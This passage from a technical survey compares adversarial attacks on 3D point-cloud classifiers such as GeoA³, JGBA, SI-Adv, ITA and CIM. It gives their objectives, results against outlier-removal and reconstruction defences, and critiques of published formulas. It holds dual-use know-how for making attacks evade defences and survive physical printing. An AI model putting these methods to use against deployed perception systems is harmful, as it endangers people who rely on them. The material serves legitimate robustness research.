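The second term is the one-way Chamfer distance from the attacked cloud to the original. In the third, $d_{p'}$ is the average squared distance from point $p'$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The weight $w_{p'}$ is 1 if $d_{p'}$ exceeds 1.1 times the standard deviation of the $d$ values, and 0 otherwise. Outlier removal uses almost the same quantity to decide which points to delete, so the penalty applies to the points most likely to be deleted.

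The penalty only concerns the spacing between points, so it hardly changes if neighbouring points move alternately up and down by a small amount, even though this makes the surface bumpy. Wen and colleagues later observed that this attack produces rugged surfaces.

Tsai and colleagues also capped each point's shift at 0.1. Because a scanner cannot capture points inside an object, they either reset inward shifts to zero or kept only the part along the surface. At each step they gave the network a different random subset of the points, so that the attack would not depend on one sample.

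They attacked PointNet++ with 20 objects from each of six classes, then rebuilt a surface from each attacked cloud and sampled new points from it. One set of samples consisted of the surface points closest to the attacked points, and the other was random. Averaging their results over the six classes gives these success rates:

| Goal of the attack | Attacked cloud | Rebuilt surface, closest points | Rebuilt surface, random points |
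|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 99.9% | 95.3% | 50.2% |
| The likeliest wrong class | 97.2% | 92.1% | 46.8% |
| A random wrong class | 71.7% | 60.8% | 6.8% |

Rebuilding the surface weakened the attacks only a little as long as the new points lay close to the attacked ones. Sampling points at random from the same surface stopped nearly all attacks with a random target. Much of the attacks' effect therefore came from where the points lay on the surface, and comparatively little from its shape.

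The attack did well against outlier removal. Tsai and colleagues tried 30 settings of the deletion rule on the clouds of closest points, and the untargeted attack succeeded at least 98.4% of the time in all of them, compared with 95.3% with no defence. Untargeted success is a lenient measure here, because deleting many points causes errors even on clean clouds, and errors caused by deletion count as successes for the attack. With random targets, success ranged from 43% under the strictest rule to 69%.

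They also printed and scanned ten of the objects, and seven still fooled the network. Most of the failures were complex shapes on which the scanner missed many points.

### Optimising through outlier removal

Ma, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *JGBA-pointcloud-attack*, dealt with the defence directly. Their joint-gradient attack, JGBA, raises the classifier's loss on two clouds at once, the full attacked cloud and what remains of it after outlier removal. Naderi and Bajić write the objective as

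$$\max_{\Delta}\; J(P+\Delta)+\lambda\, J\big(S(P+\Delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\Delta\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is again the cross-entropy loss for the true class, $S$ is outlier removal and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the defended case. Without the second term, this is an ordinary budgeted gradient attack.

$S$ either keeps a point or deletes it, and this yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. *Robust Structured Declarative Classifiers for 3D Point Clouds* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains that the attack replaces outlier removal with a linear approximation when it computes gradients. This can work because, if the list of deleted points is held fixed for one step, outlier removal just copies the remaining points. The gradient of the second term then passes straight through to those points, while the deleted points receive no gradient from that term. The attack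 therefore strengthens the shifts of points that survive the defence, and it can update the list at the next step.

Ma and colleagues' code runs the attack for 40 steps of size 0.01, with a budget of 0.1, against PointNet, two versions of PointNet++ and DGCNN. The budget probably applies to each point separately, because later measurements of the attack's $\ell_2$ norm over the whole cloud are well above 1.

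JGBA undid much of the protection that outlier removal had seemed to give. DUP-Net had restored PointNet's accuracy to 84.5% against an attack that ignored the defence. Li and colleagues reported that under JGBA, PointNet's accuracy was only about 20% with DUP-Net, and about the same with another defence that starts with outlier removal.

However, nothing in JGBA's objective keeps the surface smooth. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared JGBA with Wen and colleagues' attack, GeoA³, in untargeted attacks on PointNet. JGBA's Chamfer distance was four times as large as GeoA³'s, and its Hausdorff distance was twelve times as large, but it took 5 seconds per cloud where GeoA³ took 97.

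### The objective of GeoA³

GeoA³, short for Geometry-Aware Adversarial Attack, keeps the penalty form of Xiang and colleagues' optimisation attack but changes both the loss and the penalty. For a target class $t$ it minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp Z_t(P')}{\sum_c \exp Z_c(P')}+\beta\,\big(D_C+0.1\,D_H+1\cdot D_{curv}\big),$$

where $D_C$, $D_H$ and $D_{curv}$ are the Chamfer distance, squared Hausdorff distance and curvature change defined in the first section.

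The spike and the inflated sphere from the first section show how the terms interact. One cloud has a single point pulled out by 0.3, and in the other all 1,024 points have moved outwards by 0.02. Their penalties, before multiplication by $\beta$ and in units of $10^{-4}$, are as follows:

| Term | Spike | Inflated sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.1 × Hausdorff distance | 90 | 0.4 |
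| Curvature change | 6 | 0 |
| Total | about 97 | about 8 |

By Chamfer distance alone, the spike's penalty is one ninth of the inflated sphere's. With all three terms, it is more than eleven times the sphere's, and over 90% of it comes from the Hausdorff term. Without that term, the two penalties would be nearly equal, with the spike's slightly lower.

At each step, the Hausdorff term acts only on the point farthest from the original cloud. Once the optimiser has pulled this point back, another becomes the farthest and receives the gradient instead. Over hundreds of steps, the term therefore works like a soft limit on how far any point can move from the original cloud.

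The curvature term responds to differences between neighbours. If a point rises by a small height $h$ above its surroundings, the direction to a neighbour at distance $r$ tilts by about $h/r$. On the example sphere, the average of $1/r$ over 16 neighbours is about 8, so the point's curvature changes by about $8h$ and adds $64h^2/1024$ to the penalty. The Chamfer distance adds only $2h^2/1024$. A small isolated bump therefore adds about 30 times as much through curvature as through Chamfer distance, but a whole patch that rises together adds almost no curvature penalty except at its edges.

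The curvature term fails to limit large spikes. Curvature cannot exceed 1, so however far a point moves, the change in its own curvature adds at most 1/1024, or about $10\times10^{-4}$, to the term. If a point already 0.3 from the surface moved to twice that distance, its curvature penalty would increase little, but its Hausdorff penalty would quadruple.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the target's probability approaches 1, whereas the margin loss of the earlier attack stops falling at the boundary between two classes. The optimiser therefore continues to push the cloud deeper into the target class until the rise in the geometric penalty cancels the fall in cross-entropy. At the starting value $\beta=2{,}500$, the spike adds about 24 units to the loss and the inflated sphere adds about 2.

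Wen and colleagues minimise the objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.01. They run ten rounds of 500 steps, so attacking one cloud takes 5,000 gradient steps, compared with 40 for JGBA. Chen and colleagues needed almost half an hour per cloud when attacking a point transformer.

Later attacks have kept parts of this penalty. *Topo-ADV*, for example, penalises Chamfer distance and changes in curvature and normals, although its main aim is to change the object's topology.

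### What happens when a defence deletes points

Wen and colleagues tested GeoA³ on 250 ModelNet40 objects from ten classes. Each attack tried to get an object classified as one of the other nine classes, and the main results are for PointNet. Without a defence, every method compared succeeded 100% of the time. The outlier-removal defence then deleted a fixed share of each cloud's points, starting with those farthest from their neighbours. The first four rows of the table compare complete attacks, and the others show the effect of changing one part of an attack.

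| Attack | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | Geometric regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.80% | 0.49% | 0.177 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.63% | 0.36% | 0.09% | 0.04% | 0.166 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 23.84% | 14.50% | 11.12% | 8.12% | 0.160 |
| GeoA³ | 83.47% | 52.61% | 31.58% | 11.71% | 0.097 |
| GeoA³ without Chamfer term | 82.17% | 50.08% | 30.24% | 10.01% | 0.102 |
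| GeoA³ without Hausdorff term | 24.51% | 11.68% | 6.60% | 3.12% | 0.159 |
| GeoA³ without curvature term | 53.85% | 14.88% | 5.57% | 2.00% | 0.106 |
| GeoA³ with margin loss | 78.62% | 44.98% | 21.16% | 4.44% | 0.082 |
| Xiang and colleagues with cross-entropy | 3.21% | 1.02% | 0.62% | 0.31% | 0.196 |

Deleting those roughly ten points, one per cent of the 1,024, defeated nearly all of Xiang and colleagues' attacks, although their method can move every point. Wen and colleagues conclude that an attack with weak constraints tends to work by moving a small share of the points too far instead of moving all of them a little. This agrees with Xiang and colleagues' measurements, in which most shifts were tiny. A dense attack can thus depend on a handful of points, and the geometric penalty spreads the change over the rest.

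Results with one term removed support this explanation. Without the Hausdorff term, the attack's success rate after the defence deletes ten points falls from 83.47% to 24.51%, and the surface becomes almost as rough as in the older attacks. The curvature term matters more when the defence deletes more points. With 10% of the points deleted, the attack does slightly worse without the curvature term than without the Hausdorff term. Wen and colleagues suggest that the Hausdorff term suppresses the few worst outliers, while the curvature term spreads the change more evenly, so that heavy deletion removes less of the attack.

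The Chamfer term contributes little to GeoA³. Removing it lowers the attack's performance by one to four percentage points, depending on how much of the cloud the defence deletes. This is consistent with the weights, since the other two terms penalise a raised point far more heavily. Chamfer distance is nonetheless one of the measures that later papers use most often to compare attacks.

Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy helps only in combination with the geometric terms. Switching GeoA³ back to the margin loss lowers its success after 20% deletion from 11.71% to 4.44%, though the surface becomes smoother. Cross-entropy barely improves Xiang and colleagues' attack and makes its surfaces rougher. Pushing further into the target class apparently produces larger spikes unless the penalty prevents them.

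GeoA³'s advantage over the attack of Tsai and colleagues shrinks from 60 percentage points at 1% deletion to less than 4 at 20%. The comparison is also harsher on the older method than its original tests were, because Wen and colleagues attacked a different network, used only targeted attacks and tuned the settings themselves. Their results depend little on the number of points in the cloud, however. With 4,096 points and neighbourhoods of 64, GeoA³ still succeeded 80.80% of the time after 1% deletion. Moderate changes to the two weights also had little effect on its success.

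In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on DGCNN. After outlier removal, GeoA³ succeeded 97.4% of the time and Xiang and colleagues' attack 89.2%, a gap of 8 points instead of 82. The change from targeted to untargeted attacks probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a targeted attack makes the network label a chair as a vase, and after the defence the network labels it a lamp. Wen and colleagues count this as a failure, but it would be a success in an untargeted test because the label is still wrong. The 1.42% figure therefore doesn't mean that deleting ten points restored the correct label in the other 98.58% of cases. The victim model may also matter, although the attacks ranked similarly on DGCNN in Wen and colleagues' own targeted tests.

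### The human study

Because the argument for GeoA³ is about human perception, Wen and colleagues also asked 128 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare attacks. Each trial showed still images of an original cloud and two attacked versions that both fooled PointNet, one made with GeoA³ and one with Xiang and colleagues' attack, in random order. The participant chose the version that looked more like the original.

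Participants chose GeoA³ in 82.06% of 1,500 trials, where guessing would give 50%. No participant contributed more than 30 trials, so a few people could not have decided the result. The result suggests that people notice less distortion with GeoA³ than with the older attack, and it is better evidence of this than any of the distance measures.

The study does not show that people fail to notice GeoA³, because every participant had to choose one of two attacked clouds. Someone who saw at once that both were distorted would still pick the less distorted one. In a detection test, participants would sort a mix of attacked and clean clouds, ideally without seeing the originals, since a real observer would not have them for comparison. The study also left out Tsai and colleagues' attack, which was the stronger competitor against outlier removal. Participants saw only still images, so they could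 not turn the object around, which can reveal a bump that is invisible from the front.

### Attacking the surface instead of the sample

An attack can change the shape of the surface or rearrange the points on the same surface. Rearranging the points is useless if someone scans the object again, because the new scan will have its own arrangement. GeoA³ does little to prevent such rearrangement. When a point slides along a flat patch, for instance, its curvature stays at zero, so only the distance terms penalise the move.

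Wen and colleagues therefore designed a variant, Geo₊A³-IterNormPro, that tries to put the attack into the surface. It adds a penalty on uneven spacing, with weight 1, adapted from a method that fills in sparse point clouds:

$$D_{unif}=\frac1n\sum_{i} a_i\,b_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j}\frac{(d_{ij}-\bar d_i)^2}{\bar d_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{(m_i-\bar m)^2}{\bar m}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of points in a small ball around point $i$, and $\bar m$ is the number expected if the points were evenly spread. The distance $d_{ij}$ is from the $j$-th point in the ball to its nearest neighbour in the ball, and $\bar d_i$ is what this distance would be if the $m_i$ points formed a regular hexagonal pattern. The factor $a_i$ depends on the number of points in the ball, and $b_i$ depends on their spacing. Because the formula multiplies the two, a ball with exactly the expected number of points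 adds nothing, even if they are bunched together.

The variant also restricts how the points move. After each gradient step gives a provisional position $\tilde p'$, the algorithm finds the nearest original point $p$ and keeps only the part of the shift along its normal $n_p$:

$$p' = p+\langle \tilde p'-p,\;n_p\rangle\, n_p .$$

Each attacked point therefore ends up directly above or below an original point, and the surface swells or shrinks locally. If the gradient moves a point by 0.03 along the surface and 0.01 outwards, and its nearest original point stays the same, only the outward 0.01 remains. This kind of restriction on direction became the main idea of later attacks.

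To test the variant, Wen and colleagues took every ModelNet40 test object that the victim model classified correctly, sampled 10,000 points from each and chose targets at random. They then used a neural network to rebuild a surface from each attacked cloud, sampled new points from that surface and classified them.

| Victim model | Tsai and colleagues | Geo₊A³-IterNormPro |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 14.78% | 19.65% |
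| PointNet++ | 6.24% | 11.20% |
| DGCNN | 4.17% | 8.24% |

The variant did better on every network, but about four in five of its attacks failed on PointNet and more than nine in ten failed on DGCNN. Its resampled surfaces had roughness scores only 1–7% lower than those of Tsai and colleagues. Wen and colleagues themselves call it a small step towards attacks on the surface.

They also 3D-printed and scanned 15 of the objects, and 11 (73%) still fooled PointNet. All 15 came from attacks that had already survived the simulated test, so the 73% applies only to such attacks. If the 15 were typical of the survivors, around 14% of all the attacks on PointNet would work after printing.

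Some of the losses may come from the reconstruction and not from the attack. Miao, Dong and colleagues, in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, argue that rebuilding a surface from attacked points introduces large errors, which both weaken the attack and make the object look unnatural. They start from the original mesh instead and move its corners, so there is no surface to rebuild. To keep the shape natural, they penalise changes in Gaussian curvature, which they compute from the angles of the triangles that meet at a corner $v$:

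$$K(v)=\frac{2\pi-\sum_i\theta_i(v)}{A(v)},$$

where $A(v)$ is the area around the corner. On a flat surface the angles add up to $2\pi$ and $K$ is zero, while at the tip of a spike they add up to much less. This penalty has a gap of its own, since a flat sheet stretched to twice its size still has zero Gaussian curvature everywhere. Miao and colleagues add a term for the lengths of the triangles' edges, which helps to limit such stretching.

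## Attacks that restrict the direction in which points move, 2021–2024

GeoA³ penalises distortion but doesn't forbid any movement, so the optimiser can still push a point straight off the surface if that lowers the misclassification loss enough. Finding the right penalty weight also takes thousands of gradient steps. From 2021, several attacks instead fixed in advance the directions in which a point may move. Most allow only movement along the surface or only movement perpendicular to it, and otherwise resemble the earlier attacks. In 2019, Liu, Yu and Su had already kept points on the surface by projecting them onto the original mesh. The newer attacks estimate the surface from each point's neighbours, so they don't need a mesh.

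### Normal and tangent parts of a gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at one point and $n$ the unit normal there. The gradient splits into a part along the normal and a part in the tangent plane:

$$g=(g\cdot n)\,n+\big[g-(g\cdot n)\,n\big].$$

A small step along a unit vector $u$ changes the loss at the rate $g\cdot u$, which is largest when $u$ points the same way as $g$. Suppose the normal is $n=(0,0,1)$ and the gradient is $g=(3,4,12)$. The rate is $\sqrt{9+16+144}=13$ for the best unrestricted step, 12 for a step along the normal, and $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ for the best step in the tangent plane. To have the same effect on the loss as the unrestricted step, the normal step must be about 8% longer and the tangent step 2.6 times as long.

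Other gradients have a larger component in the tangent plane. The plane has two dimensions and the normal only one, so a gradient pointing in a random direction has on average two thirds of its squared length in the plane. Restricting the direction never makes a small step more effective. It can help the attacker only by making the resulting cloud look better, score better on distance measures or get past a defence.

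### SI-Adv

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, chose the tangent plane. Their attack, SI-Adv, assumes that a point can slide a short way along this plane without changing the object's shape. It estimates normals from neighbouring points by the covariance method, then gives each point its own coordinate system, with two axes in the tangent plane and the third along the normal. The published transformation is

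$$p'=R(p+T),\qquad p=R^{\top}p'-T,\qquad T=(p\cdot n)\,n,$$

$$R=\begin{pmatrix} n_2/s & -n_1/s & 0\\ n_1n_3/s & n_2n_3/s & -s\\ n_1&n_2&n_3\end{pmatrix},\qquad s=\sqrt{1-n_3^2}.$$

If the surface faces straight up or down, $s$ is zero and the attack uses a fixed pair of horizontal axes instead.

The new origin is supposed to lie in the tangent plane, so that the point's third coordinate is zero. Because the third row of $R$ is $n$, the printed sign of $T$ makes that coordinate $n\cdot p+p\cdot n=2\,p\cdot n$. Making it zero requires $T=-(p\cdot n)\,n$. For the point $(0.2,0.1,0.5)$ with normal $(0,0,1)$, the printed formula gives a third coordinate of 1. Setting that to zero and transforming back would put the point at a height of $-0.5$ instead of $0.5$. The error probably did no harm, because a translation leaves gradients unchanged and the attack only has to ignore the gradient's third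 entry.

The two remaining entries, $g_1$ and $g_2$, give each point a sensitivity score

$$s_i=\sqrt{g_{i1}^2+g_{i2}^2},$$

which is the fastest rate at which a move in the tangent plane can change the loss. In the example above the score is 5, and the best direction is $(3,4,0)/5$.

The white-box attack uses an untargeted version of Xiang and colleagues' margin loss, so the points stop moving once the label is wrong. At each of 50 steps, it discards $g_3$, normalises the rest of the gradient and moves the points against it with a step size of 0.007. It then transforms the cloud back to ordinary coordinates, limits the total change in each coordinate to 0.16 and re-estimates the tangent planes.

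Small steps keep a point closer to a curved surface because a tangent plane touches the surface at a single point. On a sphere of radius 1, one tangent step of length 0.35 would leave a point 0.059 above the surface. Fifty steps of 0.007, each along a new tangent plane, cover the same distance and leave it 0.0012 above.

Huang and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on ModelNet40. In the table, Chamfer distances are in units of $10^{-4}$ and Hausdorff distances in units of $10^{-2}$.

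| Attack | Success, PointNet | Chamfer, PointNet | Hausdorff, PointNet | Seconds per cloud, PointNet | Chamfer, DGCNN | Hausdorff, DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | 100.0% | 6.96 | 3.04 | 1.17 | 16.85 | 2.39 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 99.9% | 3.25 | 2.11 | 4.94 | 10.12 | 2.46 |
| SI-Adv | 99.8% | 2.15 | 2.04 | 1.32 | 6.33 | 1.27 |

On PointNet, SI-Adv takes about as long as the iterated gradient attack and has less than a third of its Chamfer distance. SI-Adv's Hausdorff distance on PointNet is slightly lower than that of Xiang and colleagues' attack. The comparison does not include GeoA³, which penalises Hausdorff distance directly.

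GeoA³ does appear in the tests of defences, all on PointNet:

| Defence | Xiang and colleagues | GeoA³ | SI-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Outlier removal | 12.0% | 69.6% | 97.4% |
| DUP-Net | 12.3% | 73.7% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% | 99.6% | 90.0% |

Outlier removal hardly affects SI-Adv, as one would expect if most points stay close to the surface. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked clouds, reverses the ranking of the attacks. This defense doesn't rely on detecting stray points, so avoiding them doesn't help the attacker, and an attack that can move points in fewer directions has fewer ways to fool the network.

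The 97.4% also depends on the settings. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that SI-Adv's success on DGCNN fell to about 50% when outlier removal compared each point with its 65 nearest neighbours. That test used a step size of 0.02, nearly three times the one Huang and colleagues used, and a larger step lets points drift further from a curved surface.

### What goes wrong at sharp edges

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SI-Adv works poorly where curvature is large, such as at edges and corners. The estimated normal can be inaccurate there, and even a point that moves along its tangent plane can leave the surface. They suggest smaller steps and more iterations, which take more time.

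Smaller steps address the second problem better than the first. Suppose a point lies exactly on the edge of a box, with its neighbours spread evenly over the two faces that meet there. By symmetry, the neighbours spread equally far in the two directions perpendicular to the edge, so the two smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and any direction perpendicular to the edge qualifies as the normal. Which one the method returns depends on chance variation in the sampling, and the "tangent" plane may point straight out into the air. A similar problem occurs at the rims of flat parts, where a point near the end of a tabletop can slide past it without leaving the plane.

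### One point per query

SI-Adv also has a version for attackers who can see only the victim model's class probabilities. The attacker uses a surrogate, a different network whose gradients are available, to compute sensitivity scores and directions, then ranks the points by sensitivity. Starting with the most sensitive point, the attack moves one point at a time by a fixed distance $\epsilon$ along its tangent direction and queries the victim model after each move. If the probability of the true class falls, the attack keeps the move. If not, it tries the opposite direction, because the victim model's gradient may have the opposite sign, and leaves the point where it was if neither move helps.

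This only works if different networks are sensitive to the same points. Huang and colleagues identified the most sensitive 30% of points in each cloud for each of four networks. Pairs of networks shared 75.8% of these points on average, compared with 30% expected by chance. The ranking of points therefore transfers between networks much better than adversarial clouds usually do.

With DGCNN as the surrogate and $\epsilon=0.32$, the attack succeeded on 95.8% of clouds against PointNet++, using 417 queries on average. SimBA, an image attack that tries coordinates in random order, succeeded on 94.9% and used 684 queries. Both attacks always succeeded against PAConv, another point cloud network, with SimBA using 73 queries and the other attack 54.

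Each accepted move shifts a different point by $\epsilon$, so the $\ell_2$ norm after $T$ moves is at most $\epsilon\sqrt T$. Fifty accepted moves of 0.32 give a norm of 2.26, several times that of a typical dense attack. The query version is closer to a sparse attack, as it moves a few dozen points a long way. It also loses much of SI-Adv's resistance to outlier removal. With that defence, success on PAConv fell from 100% to 49.2%, and the average number of queries rose to nearly 1,200. A single tangent step of 0.32 on the unit sphere ends 0.05 above the surface, about the usual distance between neighbouring points.

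### ITA and movement along the normal

A year before SI-Adv, Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, had made the opposite choice. In their attack, ITA, every point moves only along its normal $u_i$, by a signed distance $\delta_i$:

$$p'_i=p_i+\delta_i\,u_i,\qquad |\delta_i|<B .$$

The optimiser has one unknown per point instead of three. It minimises cross-entropy for a target class plus the Chamfer distance and a tenth of the Hausdorff distance, over 500 steps. The unknown sign of each normal doesn't matter, because $\delta_i$ can be negative.

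Liu and Hu argue that movement along the normals amounts to slightly enlarging or shrinking the object, which preserves its geometry. This is true if neighbouring points move together, as in the inflated sphere of the first section, but the constraint doesn't require them to. With $B=0.02$, the value Liu and Hu chose, one point can rise by 0.02 while a neighbour 0.055 away sinks by 0.02, so that the line between them slopes at 36 degrees. Only the small bound and the distance penalties limit such bumps.

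Measured distortion was nonetheless low. In targeted attacks on PointNet, all of which succeeded, ITA had an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.144, compared with 0.439 for GeoA³, and a geometric regularity of 0.067, compared with 0.097. The reported Hausdorff distances were 0.0052 for ITA and 0.0175 for GeoA³. Liu and Hu's formula squares this distance, but the published values are too large to be squares, since a shift below 0.02 has a square below 0.0004.

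They also gave other attacks the same limit on how far each point could move. With a limit of 0.02, ITA succeeded on 100% of clouds, GeoA³ on 88% and Xiang and colleagues' attack on 24%. The other two attacks could move points in any direction, so every cloud available to ITA within this limit was also available to them. The restriction must therefore have made successful clouds easier to find, or the other attacks' penalties and settings must have suited a tight limit badly.

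After outlier removal, PointNet misclassified 90.4% of ITA's clouds and 62.5% of GeoA³'s. IF-Defense, which reconstructs the cloud with a learned model of the surface, lowered these figures to 69.3% and 38.7%. The figures include all wrong labels, not only the ones the attacks targeted.

The "transfer" in ITA's name refers to a separate component. Liu and Hu train a small network to distort the attacked cloud so that the classifier labels it correctly again, then optimise the attack so that it still works after the distortion. The table shows how often clouds generated to attack PointNet also fooled other networks.

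| Attack | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| GeoA³ | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| ITA without learned distortion | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| GeoA³ with learned distortion | 49.3% | 40.8% |
| ITA with learned distortion | 54.6% | 42.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the learned distortion, which helps GeoA³ almost as much. Movement along the normal adds one to five percentage points.

### Choosing the direction by curvature

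If tangent moves fail at edges and normal moves roughen flat areas, an attack could use each where it does the least damage. *Rethinking Perturbation Directions for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of movement with free movement and found that curvature affects the two differently. Its normal-tangent attack, NTA, therefore chooses each point's direction according to the local curvature. The related *NormalAttack*, also by Tang, Shi and colleagues, moves points mainly along their normals, and the paper openly describes the result as a deformation of the shape.

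Yang, Liu and colleagues proposed two separate attacks in *Hiding Imperceptible Noise in Curvature-Aware Patches for 3D Point Cloud Attack*. Each cuts the cloud into patches and perturbs about half of the points. One moves the points of the most sharply curved patches along their normals, and the other moves the points of the smoothest patches along the tangent plane. Against PointNet on ModelNet40, the two attacks had almost identical Chamfer distances ($4.4\times10^{-4}$ and $4.5\times10^{-4}$) and Hausdorff distances (0.00197 and 0.00204). A version with randomly chosen patches and unrestricted directions had a Hausdorff distance of 0.00437.

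Matching the direction to the surface seems to help, but the experiment changed the patches and the directions together, so it doesn't show which mattered. Testing normal moves in smooth patches and tangent moves in sharp ones would have separated the two effects. Yang and colleagues' comparison with older attacks is even less reliable. Their figures for ITA and GeoA³ on PointNet and DGCNN match Liu and Hu's exactly, so the table probably compares unsquared distances with squared ones and makes both attacks look worse than they are.

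### Curvature-invariant gradients

CIM, the Curvature-Invariant Method, also restricts movement within the tangent plane. In 2024, Zhang, Gu and colleagues, in *Curvature-Invariant Adversarial Attacks for 3D Point Clouds*, pointed out that a point on a cylinder can slide along the axis without changing the shape, whereas a straight step around the cylinder takes it off the surface. CIM therefore keeps only one tangent direction per point and tries to pick one with low curvature. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\lambda_3$ of the neighbours' covariance matrix, with eigenvectors $e_1,e_2,e_3$:

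$$x'=\begin{cases} e_2 & \text{if } c<0.3,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\lambda_2e_1+\lambda_1e_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad c=\frac{\lambda_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2}} .$$

Zhang and colleagues mistakenly treat $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as the largest and smallest curvatures of the surface. These eigenvalues measure how widely the neighbours are spread. On an evenly sampled flat disc, both are positive although the curvature is zero. On an evenly sampled cylinder, the neighbours within a given distance spread slightly further along the axis than around it, so $e_1$ is the straight direction and $e_2$ the curved one. The rule then favours the direction it was meant to avoid. In small neighbourhoods this difference in spread is tiny, and random variation in the sample probably determines which direction is $e_1$.

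CIM also allows some movement along the normal, but only in one direction. Zhang and colleagues assume that moving a point along $-e_3$ preserves the shape better than moving it along $+e_3$. Their algorithm, however, keeps the normal part of the gradient only if it is negative and then subtracts it, which moves the point along $+e_3$. The sign of $e_3$, an eigenvector, is arbitrary unless the attacker orients all the normals consistently, which the published algorithm does not do.

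Their experiments on PointNet fit this reading. Hausdorff distances are in units of $10^{-2}$, and changes in Gaussian curvature in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Attack | Hausdorff distance | Change in Gaussian curvature |
|---|---|---|
| CIM without either rule | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Normal rule only | 3.63 | 5.33 |
| Tangent rule only | 3.36 | 4.24 |
| Both rules | 3.29 | 4.18 |
| SI-Adv | 3.45 | 4.54 |

The normal rule does nothing by itself. The tangent rule does reduce distortion, though perhaps not for the reason Zhang and colleagues give.

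The table also helps in judging SI-Adv, because CIM without its rules is essentially the same gradient attack with free movement. Removing the normal direction lowered the Hausdorff distance by about 5% and the change in curvature by 14%, much less than the threefold reduction in Chamfer distance that SI-Adv showed against IFGM. The measures differ, but part of SI-Adv's advantage in that test may have come from other features, such as a loss that stops pushing once the label is wrong.

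Zhang and colleagues ran all the attacks for five steps of 0.07 instead of SI-Adv's usual 50 steps of 0.007. With these larger steps, a point on the unit sphere drifts ten times as far from the surface after moving the same total distance. SI-Adv's success rate after outlier removal was 77.7%, compared with 97.4% in Huang and colleagues' tests. CIM's was 78.4%, a slight improvement on SI-Adv under settings that suit SI-Adv badly.

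### Pulling points back to the surface

The attack of Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, allows any direction but corrects it at every step. They train a network on noisy point clouds to estimate, at any position $q$, the direction in which the density of points increases fastest. Because the density is highest on the surface, this vector $F(q)$ points back towards it. The attack takes an ordinary gradient direction $d_i$ and adds a pull:

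$$d_i\leftarrow d_i+0.5\,\|p'_i-p_i\|\,\frac{F(p'_i)}{\|F(p'_i)\|}.$$

The pull grows with a point's distance from its original position, not from the surface. A point that has slid 0.05 along a tabletop is pulled as strongly as one that has risen 0.05 above it, even though $F$ has no clear direction for a point already on the surface.

With PointNet as the victim model, the field cut the Chamfer distance from $2.27\times10^{-4}$ to $1.11\times10^{-4}$, and reversing the field raised the distance to $2.57\times10^{-4}$. An effect this large is hard to reconcile with the formula. If $d_i$ has length 1, as Tang and colleagues define it, and a point has moved by 0.02, the pull has length 0.01 and turns the direction by less than one degree. The code probably gives the field more weight than the formula does.

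### Tangent or normal

Tang and colleagues also tested SI-Adv and ITA side by side, with untargeted attacks that all succeeded. These are the results on ModelNet40, with Chamfer distances in units of $10^{-4}$ and the Hausdorff distance, curvature change and earth mover's distance in units of $10^{-2}$:

| Victim model and attack | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Geometric regularity | Curvature change | Earth mover's |
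|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, SI-Adv | 2.77 | 2.60 | 0.220 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| PointNet, ITA | 2.75 | 0.41 | 0.122 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| PointNet, point-to-surface field | 1.11 | 0.36 | 0.115 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| DGCNN, SI-Adv | 7.15 | 1.69 | 0.143 | 0.67 | 2.50 |
| DGCNN, ITA | 3.25 | 0.52 | 0.114 | 0.97 | 1.36 |
| DGCNN, point-to-surface field | 1.90 | 0.32 | 0.110 | 0.52 | 1.02 |

On PointNet, the two older attacks have nearly equal Chamfer distances, but ITA changes the curvature twice as much as SI-Adv because moving points along the normal alters the surface itself. SI-Adv has a lower earth mover's distance, so it moves the average point less, but it moves some points much further, and its Hausdorff distance is six times ITA's. ITA discourages such long moves with a tight limit and a Hausdorff penalty, and SI-Adv has no equivalent of either, so direction alone can't explain the difference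 in Hausdorff distance. ITA did worse on another dataset, ShapeNet Part, where its Chamfer distance on DGCNN was more than twice SI-Adv's.

In principle, a perfect tangent attack would leave the shape untouched, because a tangent move only changes where the cloud samples the surface. SI-Adv falls well short of this. On PointNet, its geometric regularity score, which measures the roughest spot in the cloud, is nearly double that of the attack with the point-to-surface field. Adding the field to SI-Adv lowered the score from 0.220 to 0.160 and the Hausdorff distance by almost a third, so some of SI-Adv's points must have left the surface. Those points may account for some of its near-perfect success, since Liu, Yu and Su's mesh projection, which kept every point on the surface, succeeded far less often. However, that attack also confined each point to its own triangle, so its results don't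 show how much an attacker could achieve by resampling alone.

Rearranging the points is enough if the attacker feeds the cloud directly to a classifier, but an attack that has to survive printing and rescanning must change the surface, which requires moving points along the normal.

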